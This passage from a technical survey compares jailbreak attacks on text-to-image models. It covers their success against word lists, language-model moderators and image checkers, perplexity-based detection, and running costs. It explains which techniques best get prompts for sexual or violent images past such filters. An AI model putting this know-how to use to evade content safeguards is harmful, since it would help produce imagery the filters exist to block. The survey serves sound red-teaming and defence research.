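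The image checker alone wouldn't reduce the rate to 5%, since it missed nearly half of the harmful images in the benchmark's own test. GPT-4o-mini probably caused most of the remaining drop. The 83% measures how often prompts that avoid a known word list make an otherwise unprotected model draw adult content, while the 4.75% measures how often the attack also gets past a language model and an image checker that it wasn't designed for.

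### What four attempts are worth

The original test also shows how much the number of images per prompt affects a success rate. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, MMA-Diffusion's ASR-1 was 67.54% and its ASR-4 was 83.37%. Suppose every image had the same 67.54% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in four would then be

1 − (1 − 0.6754)⁴ = 1 − 0.3246⁴ ≈ 0.989.

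If attempts failed independently, only about 11 prompts in 1,000 would fail all four times, but in the reported results about 166 did. The failures must therefore cluster on certain prompts.

A simple model gives an idea of how strongly they cluster. Suppose a share f of the prompts can work, each with the same chance p per image, and the rest never work. Then

f · p = 0.6754 and f · [1 − (1 − p)⁴] = 0.8337,

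which gives f ≈ 0.83 and p ≈ 0.81. In this model, one prompt in six never works, and the others work about four times in five. Real prompts presumably cover a whole range between these extremes.

The table applies the same model to the paper's two other open models. The researchers sent them prompts optimized on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Target | ASR-1 | ASR-4 if all images were independent | Reported ASR-4 | Prompts that can work | Chance per image for those prompts |
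|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 67.5% | 98.9% | 83.4% | 83% | 81% |
| SDXL | 44.8% | 90.7% | 73.7% | 76% | 59% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium setting | 53.4% | 95.3% | 76.7% | 77% | 69% |

If the model is roughly right, moving to SDXL made the prompts less reliable but stopped relatively few of them from working at all. This matters to an attacker who can retry, because extra attempts help only if a prompt sometimes works.

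Some of the clustering may come from the judges. A classifier that misses a certain kind of picture will probably miss it in all four images, so a prompt that works every time can be recorded as failing every time.

Clustering also makes it hard to convert one measure into the other. If images succeeded independently, an ASR-4 of 83.37% would imply an ASR-1 of 1 − 0.1663^(1/4), or about 36%, but the reported ASR-1 is nearly twice that. Papers should therefore report both measures, because the formula can't make an ASR-4 comparable with single-image results.

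### How much the search adds on open models

*MMA-Diffusion* also includes a baseline of about 1,000 human-written prompts with a sexual theme from the I2P collection. The table gives the ASR-4, averaged over the three judges.

| Target | Human-written prompts | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 61.3% | 83.4% |
| SDXL | 7.3% | 73.7% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium setting | 33.4% | 76.7% |

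On the oldest model, human-written I2P prompts succeeded about 22 percentage points less often than MMA-Diffusion, without any optimization. On SDXL, hardly any of the human-written prompts worked, and the attack was far ahead. The comparison is uneven because MMA-Diffusion started from 1,000 explicit descriptions, whereas many I2P prompts produce explicit images by accident and don't describe a particular picture. A better control would be to run the 1,000 descriptions with the word filter switched off, which would show how much of the model's tendency to produce explicit images remains after the descriptions are converted into adversarial text.

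MMA-Diffusion's lead over the three automated baselines is smaller than the paper's averages suggest, because the averages printed for all three baselines are too low. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the greedy baseline had an ASR-4 of 37.89%, 35.90% and 36.90% under the three judges. These scores average 36.90%, but the paper prints 29.10%. With the averages corrected, MMA-Diffusion still leads the best baseline, but by 46 points instead of 54.

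### Five attacks behind the same filters

Jin and colleagues tested five attacks with the same filters and judge, which removes many of the differences above. Besides MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell and SneakyPrompt, they tested PGJ and DACA, which have a language model rewrite the request. PGJ replaces sensitive terms with harmless terms for things that look similar. DACA splits the request into characters, actions, objects and scenes, and rewrites each part separately.

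The results cover seven models: Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, HunyuanDiT, CogView3 and FLUX.1-dev. The table gives the range over these models, except in the fourth column, which gives averages.

| Attack | Bypass rate | Attack success rate | Average success rate | Success rate after human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 6.75–8.25% | 6.75–8.25% | 7.7% | 6.25–8.25% |
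| DACA | 54.00–58.50% | 4.75–8.25% | 6.4% | 4.25–8.00% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 4.25–5.25% | 4.25–5.25% | 4.8% | 4.00–5.00% |
| PGJ | 49.75–52.25% | 1.75–6.00% | 4.0% | 1.25–5.50% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.50–0.75% | 0.50–0.75% | 0.6% | 0–0.50% |

No attack succeeded with more than 8.25% of the requests on any model. SneakyPrompt had or tied for the highest success rate on six of the seven models, so the feedback loop did somewhat better than the two methods that use an encoder. Its lead over MMA-Diffusion is about 12 prompts out of 400. The results from the seven models aren't independent evidence of that lead, because all seven were tested on the same 400 requests behind the same filters.

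PGJ and DACA got about half their prompts past both checks, but only about one in thirteen of PGJ's passing prompts and one in nine of DACA's produced a harmful image. GPT-4o still classified 30% to 48% of the images from these two attacks as matching the original request, which means many images kept the subject and lost only the objectionable content.

For the other three attacks, the bypass rate and the success rate are identical on every model. Taken literally, every prompt that passed the filters produced a harmful image. This could happen if one harmful image out of ten counted as a success, because MMA-Diffusion's prompts are fairly reliable once they get through. The researchers may instead have counted a bypass for these attacks only when the image was harmful. In that case the success rates would still be right, but the bypass rates would be too low to compare with those of PGJ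 and DACA.

Five annotators decided by majority vote whether an image was harmful. Over the whole table, they confirmed 614 of the 657 images that GPT-4o classified as harmful, or 93%. Ring-A-Bell is the exception, with only 7 of 18 confirmed. Jin and colleagues count an attack as successful only when both GPT-4o and the human majority classify the image as harmful. Harmful images that GPT-4o missed therefore count as failures, so the true success rates may be slightly higher than the table suggests.

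The choice of image model made little difference. Averaged over the five attacks, success rates on the seven models ranged from 4.2% for SDXL to 5.3% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. These results don't support Jin and colleagues' own claim that Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL tend to be more vulnerable than newer models. Every test used the same filters, which seem to have decided most of the outcomes.

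These results are better evidence about the attacks themselves if the prompts were re-optimized against the benchmark's filters, but the paper doesn't describe doing so for any attack. MMA-Diffusion's search can exclude listed words, but it can't adapt to GPT-4o-mini. SneakyPrompt could adapt, because it learns from refusals, but only if the researchers ran it against the complete system. Its results look more like those of a fixed set of prompts. It succeeded with exactly 33 of the 400 requests on each of three models, which would be unlikely if a separate random search had produced the prompts each time.

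If the prompts were fixed, the benchmark measured how well old attacks transfer to a new moderator, a test in which a feedback loop loses its main advantage. If SneakyPrompt ran against GPT-4o-mini and succeeded only 8% of the time, that would be much better news for defenders. The paper should have made clear which was the case.

### AutoPrompt against white-box searches

Liu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between a feedback loop and searches that have access to the denoiser. They tested their loop, AutoPrompt, and P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and Ring-A-Bell on models protected by ESD, Receler, AdvUnlearn and Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD). As in the P4D audit, they used I2P prompts that the protected model had handled safely, and one flagged image out of three counted as a success. NudeNet flagged nudity and Q16 flagged violence.

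| Safeguard | Content | Test prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D, both versions pooled | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | nudity | 200 | 18.5% | 41.5% | 61.5% |
| SLD, maximum setting | nudity | 200 | 52.0% | 62.5% | 70.5% |
| Receler | nudity | 200 | 16.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | nudity | 200 | 3.0% | 9.5% | 30.5% |
| ESD | violence | 84 | 52.4% | 67.9% | 73.8% |
| SLD, maximum setting | violence | 242 | 28.5% | 31.0% | 20.7% |
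| Receler | violence | 116 | 37.1% | 67.2% | 44.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | violence | 97 | 35.1% | 60.8% | 66.0% |

P4D succeeds more often than AutoPrompt in three of the eight comparisons, although Liu and colleagues say that AutoPrompt has the highest success rate by a significant margin. AutoPrompt is clearly ahead on nudity for ESD and AdvUnlearn, and P4D is clearly ahead on violence for Receler and SLD. The other four differences between them could be due to chance. For example, P4D's lead of five percentage points on nudity for Receler is ten prompts out of 200. Ring-A-Bell's success rate never exceeded 2.5%.

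A smaller test on SLD used 100 prompts for each of three other types of content. The two methods tied at 25% on illegal activity, while AutoPrompt led by three percentage points on self-harm and five on shocking images. These margins are too small to show which method succeeds more often.

The comparison's word filter also favours AutoPrompt. Liu and colleagues rejected every prompt that contained a word from their list, which had 23 entries for nudity and 17 for violence. AutoPrompt's search penalizes those words and fragments that would combine to form one of them. The other methods had no such penalty, so they could produce prompts containing words that the filter would reject.

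When Liu and colleagues removed the word penalty from AutoPrompt in an ablation, the filter blocked 87% of its prompts instead of 2%, and its success rate fell from 61.5% to 9.5%, far below P4D's 41.5% in the first row of the table. Of the 13% of prompts that still passed the filter, nearly three quarters succeeded, compared with 63% of the passing prompts in the full method. The penalty therefore seems to weaken the prompts a little while getting nearly all of them past the filter.

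A white-box search could also avoid the listed words, as MMA-Diffusion does. P4D could skip them when it rounds its vectors to real tokens, so the comparison would have been fairer if P4D had also received the list.

Without the word filter, P4D might have matched AutoPrompt against ESD. In the earlier audit by Chin and colleagues, which had no such filter, the same pooled version of P4D defeated ESD for 67% of nudity prompts. This is weak evidence because the two papers used different test prompts. Against SLD's maximum setting, P4D succeeded more often with the filter (62.5%) than in the audit (53%), even though the filter should have made its task harder.

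Still, the word filter is a reasonable test. A blocked prompt is useless to someone who has to get past a filter, and AutoPrompt had a real advantage there. But the table measures both how well each search finds weaknesses in the protected model and whether the search's developers thought of the word list. An auditor who wants to know whether a concept is still in the model needs only the first measurement.

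Liu and colleagues also sent AutoPrompt's successful nudity prompts to the other protected models. Of the 123 that had defeated ESD, only 12 also defeated AdvUnlearn. Of the 61 that had defeated AdvUnlearn, 39 also defeated ESD, 43 defeated Receler and 47 defeated SLD. So if a tester can search against only one model, the best choice is probably the one that is hardest to attack. The search will find fewer prompts, but a larger share of them will work on other models.

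### The judge can matter more than the method

Ma and colleagues compare four black-box loops and no white-box method, so their results don't show which family succeeds more often. They do show how much a success rate depends on the judge. They compared their own method, ADVPIE, with FLIRT, Groot and ART. Groot rewrites prompts using a tree of their meanings, and ART uses models fine-tuned to write prompts. Each method started from 30 harmless prompts in each of 11 categories and refined them over 20 rounds. A prompt succeeded if OpenAI's moderation tool classified its text as safe and the judge flagged at least one of its three images.

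The table gives the results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large under three automated judges.

| Judge | ADVPIE | FLIRT | ART | Groot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, a general model that reads text and images | 57.83% | 50.06% | 45.08% | 22.24% |
| LLaVA Guard, a model trained to assess image safety | 45.41% | 43.36% | 34.42% | 17.71% |
| Google's SafeSearch | 1.70% | 1.31% | 1.58% | 0.47% |

FLIRT's success rate was 50.06%, 43.36% or 1.31%, depending on the judge. Changing the judge from Gemma to SafeSearch changed the success rate far more than changing the method from Groot to ADVPIE.

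SafeSearch gives such low rates partly because it mainly detects adult and violent content, while the 11 categories also include spam, election material and public health. An image of an inbox full of fake offers can count as a success in the spam category, but SafeSearch is not designed to flag it. *MMA-Diffusion* tested only adult content, which is easier to define. This may explain why its three judges agreed much more closely, with ASR-4s between 80% and 85% on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

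The method with the highest average success rate may also not be the best in the category a tester cares about. On the commercial Stable Diffusion API, ADVPIE had the highest overall rate, at 50% as judged by Gemma. In the sexual category, though, it succeeded 15.5% of the time, behind ART at 31.5% and Groot at 18.5%. It also ranked third in that category when LLaVA Guard was the judge.

These rates probably have a different denominator from those in most other papers. Most of the percentages for single categories equal a whole number divided by 600, which is 30 starting prompts times 20 rounds. Ma and colleagues therefore seem to count every prompt that the loop tried. A loop that succeeded once in each run of 20 would score 5% by this count, but 100% in SneakyPrompt's evaluation, which counts whether a search ever succeeds.

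The three automated judges mostly rank the methods in the same order. ADVPIE comes first under all three on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Flux, and Groot comes last on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. This makes the rankings more reliable than the absolute rates, but they can still depend on the judge. On a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with safety training, FLIRT leads ADVPIE by 33% to 30% under Gemma, but ADVPIE leads by less than one point under LLaVA Guard.

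Ma and colleagues also asked three people to judge whether each prompt looked harmless and whether its image was harmful, for 220 prompts and images per method on each model. Even with human judges, the success rate depended heavily on how many had to agree. For ADVPIE on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, it was 36.5% if one annotator was enough, 12% if a majority had to agree, and 3% if all three did.

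The human majority's 12% is about a fifth of Gemma's figure. Some of the difference may come from the prompts rather than the images. Several of Ma and colleagues' published example prompts passed a commercial filter but describe gore openly, and a person would be unlikely to call them harmless. Jin and colleagues' annotators agreed with GPT-4o much more often, but they only had to confirm that an image was harmful. GPT-4o is also probably a more accurate judge than the small version of Gemma that Ma and colleagues used.

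ADVPIE does better relative to FLIRT in the human ratings than in the automated ones. On Flux, it succeeded about twice as often as FLIRT by majority vote of the annotators (11% to 5%), but only about 1.2 times as often by Gemma's ratings (59% to 49%). On the safety-trained version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLIRT had the higher success rate in Gemma's ratings, but ADVPIE led by 11.5% to 6% in the human majority vote.

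The choice of judge also affects which model looks safer. With Gemma as the judge, ADVPIE succeeded 59% of the time on Flux and 33% on a safety-trained version of Stable Diffusion 2.1. When success was decided by a majority of human judges, the rates were 11% for Flux and 15% for the safety-trained model. The safety training therefore appears to have helped a great deal only when Gemma is the judge.

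## Can people and filters read the prompts?

Ring-A-Bell's prompts look like words and broken syllables in no particular order, while AutoPrompt's look like ordinary picture descriptions with an odd ending. This affects how easily a service can catch them. A moderator can see that a jumbled prompt is strange even without knowing what image it is meant to produce, but has to judge a fluent one by its meaning.

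### Why token search produces gibberish

The embedding objective ignores grammar, so a search for "a lighthouse in thick fog" might produce "mist beacon coast tower grey" or a string with half of the word "lighthouse" joined to other text.

*MMA-Diffusion* starts its search from 20 random letters, so it has no sentence to preserve. It changes the letters over 500 steps, choosing the best of 512 candidates at each step. Many tokens in CLIP's vocabulary are fragments that make sense only inside a longer word, and the search does nothing to put the rest of the word next to them.

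### Perplexity

Researchers usually measure readability by perplexity, which is how improbable a language model finds a text. For a prompt x of N tokens,

perplexity(x) = exp( −(1/N) · Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ),

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. Suppose a model gives the four words of "The dog barked loudly" the probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 0.0025, and the perplexity is (1/0.0025)^(1/4), or about 4.5. If "spoon" replaces "loudly" and has a probability of 0.00001, the perplexity rises to about 56.

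One strange word raises perplexity less in a longer prompt. In the four-word sentence, the swap multiplied the perplexity by more than twelve. In a 20-word prompt, the same swap would raise it by only about 66%. An attack that adds a few odd tokens to a long description is therefore harder to detect by perplexity than one that replaces the whole prompt.

A perplexity of 100 means the model's uncertainty at each token was equal to a choice among 100 equally likely options. If ordinary prompts score around 100, there are roughly 100¹⁶, or 10³², plausible prompts of sixteen tokens, out of about 10⁷⁵ possible ones. That is about 10⁴³ unreadable prompts for every readable one. Unless the good matches are heavily concentrated in readable text, a search that ignores grammar will nearly always find gibberish.

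### How the methods score

Liu and colleagues measured prompts with the language model Qwen2.5-7B. The standard deviations are the square roots of the variances they published. Dong and colleagues used GPT-2, an older and smaller model, to compare three earlier attacks with JailFuzzer, a loop in which language-model agents rewrite the request. Their figures are ranges because they averaged each combination of image model and filter separately.

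| Method | Mean perplexity (Qwen2.5-7B) | Standard deviation | Range of means (GPT-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 11,646 | 9,841 | 4,985–87,553 |
| P4D, both versions pooled | 4,599 | 7,963 | not measured |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 2,776 | 11,697 | not measured |
| SneakyPrompt | not measured | not measured | 338–1,147 |
| AutoPrompt | 167 | 110 | not measured |
| DACA | not measured | not measured | 38–80 |
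| JailFuzzer | not measured | not measured | 28–39 |

The order in the Qwen column roughly follows how much human-written text each attack keeps. Ring-A-Bell keeps none, one version of P4D keeps the original prompt, and UnlearnDiffAtk and AutoPrompt always keep it. AutoPrompt also uses a language model to generate the text it adds. Ring-A-Bell's highest GPT-2 score is worse than the score of about 50,000 that a model would get by guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,000 or so tokens.

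UnlearnDiffAtk's standard deviation is more than four times its mean perplexity of 2,776, so a small number of extreme prompts must account for much of that mean. For example, the published mean and variance would fit a set in which 95% of prompts had a perplexity of 92 and the other 5% had one of about 53,800. The typical prompt would then look more natural than AutoPrompt's. The real distribution is surely less extreme, but we can't tell from the published figures how strange a typical UnlearnDiffAtk prompt is. Medians would have been more useful.

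AutoPrompt also has an advantage because its search minimizes

−(similarity to unsafe content) + λ · (−Σₜ ln p(sₜ | everything before it)),

where sₜ are the tokens of the suffix. The second term is the perplexity formula without the average and the exponential. Liu and colleagues computed it with Llama-3.1-8B and used Qwen only for the final measurement, which is a sensible precaution. But two language models trained on similar text will agree about most sentences, so a method that lowers perplexity under one will tend to lower it under the other.

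Readability depends on whether the candidates come from a token vocabulary or a language model, not on the searcher's level of access. SneakyPrompt is a black-box loop, but its prompts had about ten times higher perplexity than JailFuzzer's, or more, because it replaces sensitive words with meaningless fragments. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark of safety tests for image generators, groups it with the white-box MMA-Diffusion as "pseudoword-based". On all three versions of Stable Diffusion, SneakyPrompt's perplexity was also higher against a trained text classifier than against a word list. This fits its design, since it replaces another word after repeated refusals.

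### What gives an optimized prompt away

Jin and colleagues tested filters on prompts from MMA-Diffusion, with and without the words that aren't in a dictionary. They also measured how often each filter caught ordinary sexual prompts and how often it blocked harmless prompts from real users.

| Filter | Ordinary sexual prompts caught | MMA-Diffusion prompts caught | Caught after cleaning | Harmless prompts blocked |
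|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 30.5% | 13.2% | 13.6% | 1.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 69.7% | 70.7% | 69.5% | 0.1% |
| Google's text moderation | 71.4% | 83.5% | 76.8% | 9.6% |
| DistilBERT, a small trained classifier | 75.6% | 98.2% | 95.2% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.8% | 98.5% | 87.9% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 99.1% | 87.5% | 54.8% |

The word list still caught 13.2% of the prompts, probably because it differs from the list that MMA-Diffusion's search avoided.

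All ten learned filters for which Jin and colleagues report these figures caught MMA-Diffusion's prompts more often than ordinary sexual prompts. So the optimization that got the prompts past the word list seems to have made them easier for learned filters to detect. This may be partly because *MMA-Diffusion* started from more explicit material, captions that an automatic rating had scored above 0.99 out of 1 for explicitness. But the attack also brings each prompt closer in meaning to its target, and a filter that represents meaning in a similar way is likely to detect that meaning.

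These high detection rates must come mostly from the prompts' real words, because without the non-dictionary words GPT-4o-mini still caught 87.9% and OpenAI's tool caught almost as many as before. Jin and colleagues attribute Ring-A-Bell's very low bypass rate to random tokens that a language model easily detects. They don't test this explanation, and the larger cause could be that Ring-A-Bell's search doesn't avoid explicit words.

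The nonsense still has some cost for the attacker when the moderator is a language model. Out of 1,000 prompts, GPT-4o-mini would let through 15 in their original form and 121 after cleaning. And cleaning does little damage to the attack. *MMA-Diffusion* had GPT-3.5 delete non-dictionary words and special characters, and 87% of the cleaned prompts still produced explicit images. (The paper describes this both as 870 of 1,000 prompts and as a share of those that had worked before cleaning, so the exact rate is uncertain.)

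Cleaning prompts is therefore a poor defence on its own, and it can weaken the rest of the system. The image model still responds to the text that remains after cleaning. Stripping out nonsense before moderation also removes a clue useful to the moderator, so the moderator should see the original text.

### Gibberish filters and ordinary users

A more direct defence is to block any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold, but the threshold is difficult to choose. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests such a filter on language models and sets the threshold at the lowest value that lets every original prompt through. Dong and colleagues did much the same for images, using the highest perplexity in their set of 200 forbidden requests. Both methods base the threshold on the prompt with the highest perplexity in the reference set, so a single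 unusual prompt makes the filter more lenient. JailFuzzer kept a bypass rate of 100% against the filter, needing 7.8 queries on average instead of 7.0.

That is unsurprising for an attack that writes fluent sentences. The more serious problem is that people who use image generators often don't write sentences. *Words Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) analyses DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts from real users, and many of its examples are a phrase followed by a list of style keywords, such as "onion very sad crying big tears cartoon, 3d render". A model trained on ordinary prose would assign this prompt a low probability, although a person understands it at once.

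*Erased but Exploitable* (2026), which presents a black-box attack called BEAP, reports that the original human-written prompts from I2P had a mean perplexity of 505 and that a gibberish detector flagged 51% of them. Ring-A-Bell's prompts had a mean perplexity of 4,736, so a threshold could separate many of them from the originals. BEAP's prompts scored between 569 and 653, close to the originals. The detector flagged only 26% to 33% of them, so a service that used it as a filter would block the human-written prompts more often than BEAP's.

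*Erased but Exploitable* concludes that BEAP's text is "fully readable and grammatically well-formed", but the figures show only that the prompts look no stranger to the detector than I2P's do. That is a low standard, because the detector flags half of I2P.

False alarms matter most when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, 100 of them from MMA-Diffusion and the rest harmless. At the rates in the table above, GPT-4o-mini would catch 98 or 99 of the 100 and block about 138,000 harmless prompts. OpenAI's moderation tool would catch 71 and block about 1,400. The DistilBERT classifier would catch 98 and block about 22,000, but it misses most ordinary prompts about violence and illegal activity. A service could run the cheaper filters on every prompt and send only suspicious ones to a language model. High perplexity would be a reasonable way to choose which prompts to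 send, though it is a bad reason to refuse them.

### What readable prompts cost the attacker

Readable prompts avoid the perplexity filter, but a moderator can understand them. In ADVPIE's ablation, OpenAI's moderation tool passed only 55% of the prompts, even though a language model wrote them and the search rewarded text that looked harmless. Ma and colleagues found that the share fell to 38% when they removed the guidance from past scores. The attacker can soften the wording further, but the image may then lose the forbidden content, as happened with most of the PGJ and DACA prompts that got past the filters in JailbreakDiffBench.

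In AutoPrompt's ablation, Liu and colleagues removed one part of the search objective at a time, which separates readability from avoiding forbidden words. The results appear to be for nudity on ESD, since the full method's success rate is the same as in that test.

| Version of AutoPrompt | Success rate | Mean perplexity | Blocked by the word filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 61.5% | 167 | 2% |
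| No similarity to unsafe pictures | 38.5% | 175 | 1% |
| No similarity to unsafe words | 30.5% | 67 | 1% |
| No perplexity penalty | 35.0% | 198 | 1% |
| No banned-word penalty | 9.5% | 171 | 87% |

The prompts in the last row were about as readable as the full method's, so readability gave no protection against the word list.

Removing the perplexity penalty made the prompts only somewhat less readable. Their mean perplexity rose from 167 to 198, still far below that of any token search, because the language model writes plausible text even without the penalty. In this test, removing the penalty also lowered the attack's success rate from 61.5% to 35%. The reason is unclear, but the penalty may have kept the search among phrases that the language model could learn to reproduce during fine-tuning.

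The version that ignored unsafe words is a better sign of a trade-off. It had by far the lowest perplexity, 67, but succeeded half as often as the full method. Pulling the image towards forbidden concepts seems to make the text less natural. Liu and colleagues concede that favouring low perplexity and filter evasion may sometimes weaken the attack, for example when an overly strict banned-word penalty suppresses words the attack needs.

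A white-box search could accept similar constraints. *MMA-Diffusion* notes that its search can be limited to real words. That would remove the broken fragments, but making the prompts grammatical would also require a perplexity term like AutoPrompt's. Each restriction leaves fewer prompts to choose from, so the best available match to the target cannot improve and may get worse.

### What a developer learns from each kind

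When a readable prompt succeeds, a developer can see what it describes and guess why the safeguards missed it. They can write variations, check whether those also succeed, and add the whole group to a moderation model's training data. Readable prompts are also closer to what ordinary users type, so they can reveal failures that people might cause by accident.

A low-perplexity prompt may still describe a picture that no one would ask for, because perplexity measures only how plausibly each word follows from the ones before it. In some of AutoPrompt's published examples, the suffix includes short sentences that have little to do with the image. To find out whether users are likely to encounter a failure, a developer would have to search the service's logs for similar requests.

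An unreadable prompt that works shows that the model responds to a forbidden concept even without a description in normal language. The weakness is in how the encoder or the denoiser represents the concept. Blocking one string achieves little, because the search can produce another. The effect usually doesn't come from a single token. *MMA-Diffusion* attributes it to the whole set of tokens, and most prompts still work after cleaning, which supports this. The useful response is to change the model, then run the search again to see whether it still succeeds.

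Human judgments of the prompts would help settle which kind of prompt a method produces, but few are available. Ma and colleagues' annotators judged both the prompts and the images, but the published success rates combine the two. Separate figures would show how often a prompt that passes a filter would also pass a human moderator.

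## What does each method cost to run?

Prompt searches use four resources: graphics memory (mainly for computing gradients), computing time, images generated by the target, and queries to a service that charges for them or limits them. The last two are often the same. Each image takes seconds of computing time for an auditor who runs the target on their own machine, while an outsider pays money and uses up part of an allowance.

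| Method | Gradients through | Images during the search | Queries to the live target |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MMA-Diffusion* (text attack) | text encoder | none | none |
| Ring-A-Bell | nothing | none | none |
| P4D | denoiser | one every 50 updates | none |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | denoiser | none needed by the objective | none |
| SneakyPrompt | a small policy network | one per prompt that passes the prompt filter | one per attempt |
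| DiffZOO | nothing (estimated from queries) | one per query | hundreds or thousands |
| JailFuzzer, ICER | nothing | one or more per prompt sent | one or more per prompt sent |
| AutoPrompt | its own language model | hundreds per training prompt, then none | the same |

### Memory

To compute a gradient, a program has to store the intermediate results of every layer that the gradient passes through. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, the text encoder has about 123 million parameters and the denoiser about 860 million, so an attack that computes gradients through the denoiser needs much more memory than one that uses only the text encoder. P4D also has to load a second, unprotected denoiser, but UnlearnDiffAtk does not.

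*MMA-Diffusion* ran its experiments on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Its image-editing attack needs gradients through the denoiser. To make this feasible on one card, the paper used eight denoising steps for the attack, compared with the 100 it used to generate Stable Diffusion images.

Black-box searches don't need gradients through the target, but they can need more memory than white-box ones. JailFuzzer runs a vision-language model and a language model, each with 13 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, each takes about 26 GB, so the pair doesn't fit on one 48 GB card unless they are stored at lower precision. Chin, Chen and colleagues (2024) say in *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay* that JailFuzzer needs at least two such cards. Their own method, ICER, uses a single language model with 7 billion parameters.

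JailFuzzer uses a second model to save queries. This model ranks candidate prompts locally, and only the best one goes to the target. When Dong and colleagues removed it, the search needed more queries. Trading local computation for fewer queries makes sense for someone who pays for each query, but less so for someone who runs the target on their own machine.

### Minutes per prompt

The table lists published running times. Where a paper gives only a total, I divided it by the number of prompts. The figures from Dang and colleagues appear to be totals for 100 prompts.

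| Method | Source of the timing | Hardware | Reported time | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | *MMA-Diffusion* | one RTX 4090 | 380 seconds for one prompt | 6.3 min |
| Ring-A-Bell | Liu and colleagues | not stated | 27.5 hours for 200 | 8.3 min |
| Ring-A-Bell | Dang and colleagues | not stated | about 24 hours for 100 | 14.4 min |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Liu and colleagues | not stated | 33.0 hours for 200 | 9.9 min |
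| P4D | Liu and colleagues | not stated | 76.5 hours for 200 | 23.0 min |
| SneakyPrompt | Dang and colleagues | not stated | 0.6–0.7 hours for 100 | 0.4 min |
| DiffZOO-Lite (random synonyms) | Dang and colleagues | not stated | 2.2–2.3 hours for 100 | 1.4 min |
| DiffZOO | Dang and colleagues | not stated | 32.1–40.3 hours for 100 | 19–24 min |

Only rows from the same source are comparable. The two times listed for Ring-A-Bell differ by a factor of 1.7, so hardware or settings alone could explain a difference of that size between papers. MMA-Diffusion's 6.3 minutes therefore don't show that it is faster than UnlearnDiffAtk.

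MMA-Diffusion's search uses the encoder to score 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, so its running time works out to about 1.5 milliseconds per candidate. Generating 256,000 images at one second each would take almost three days.

Prompts from encoder-only searches can also be reused across models, an advantage the table doesn't show. Ring-A-Bell never uses the protected model, so an auditor can run it once and try the same prompts on every model, while P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk have to start again for each one. Comparing four safeguards would take about 27.5 hours in total with Ring-A-Bell, but 306 hours with P4D.

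DiffZOO's random-synonym version took about 1.4 minutes per prompt. The full method, which uses feedback, took 14 to 18 times as long and raised average success by roughly 8 to 13 percentage points. A tester would probably do better to run the random version first and use the full search only on prompts where that fails.

### Queries per success

Dang and colleagues don't report how many queries DiffZOO makes, but their settings imply a minimum. A search that never succeeds goes through five optimization steps. Each step averages 16 gradient estimates, and each estimate uses 12 pairs of queries:

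5 × 16 × 12 × 2 = 1,920 queries,

plus 48 for the prompts it tries as attacks. This assumes that one pair of queries serves every weight at once. The published formula gives each weight its own estimate. A 20-token prompt with 20 synonyms per token has 420 weights, which would bring the total to about 800,000 queries. The reported 24 minutes per prompt rule that out, so the shared version is more likely.

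The other loops need far fewer. The table shows the average number of queries that SneakyPrompt and JailFuzzer needed to find a working prompt.

| Safeguard | SneakyPrompt | JailFuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| word list | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Stable Diffusion's own checker | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| trained text classifier | about 20 | 15.5 |
| DALL·E 3 | not measured | 15.3 |

The SneakyPrompt figures come from its own paper. Based on them, JailFuzzer seems to have a modest lead on the two harder filters, but Dong and colleagues report a much wider gap from their own runs of SneakyPrompt.

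The average number of queries depends on how closely the image must match the original request. With Stable Diffusion's own checker, JailFuzzer needed 4.1 queries at the loosest similarity threshold Dong and colleagues tested and 23.2 at the strictest. This nearly sixfold difference, from changing one setting, is larger than any gap between the two methods in the table.

The number of queries per success also depends on whether the average includes failed searches. On DALL·E 3, JailFuzzer found a working prompt for 82% of requests, and its settings allow up to 54 queries per request. If the average of 15.3 queries covers every request, each success took about 19. If it covers only the successful searches and the failed ones used all 54, each success took about 27. The paper defines the figure as the number of queries used to find a jailbreak prompt, which fits the second reading better.

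ICER works on a whole set of requests at once. It shows its language model some of the earlier prompts that worked, so a success on one request can help with the next. The nudity test ran for 2,000 rounds with five candidate prompts each, or 10,000 prompts for 466 requests. ICER succeeded on 48.7% of the requests against ESD and 17.6% against AdvUnlearn, or about 44 and 122 prompts per success. The number of images is higher, since ICER generates three for each prompt that passes a similarity check. These figures aren't comparable with JailFuzzer's because the safeguards and the definition of success differ.

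ICER's rate also depends on when the search stops. When Chin and colleagues extended the search until 300 rounds in a row had produced no new success, the rate against ESD rose to 60.9%. In their nudity test, a version with fixed examples did better than the one that learns for roughly the first 140 rounds, or 700 prompts, so a tester limited to a few hundred queries would have no reason to prefer the version that learns.

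### Is AutoPrompt a thousand times faster?

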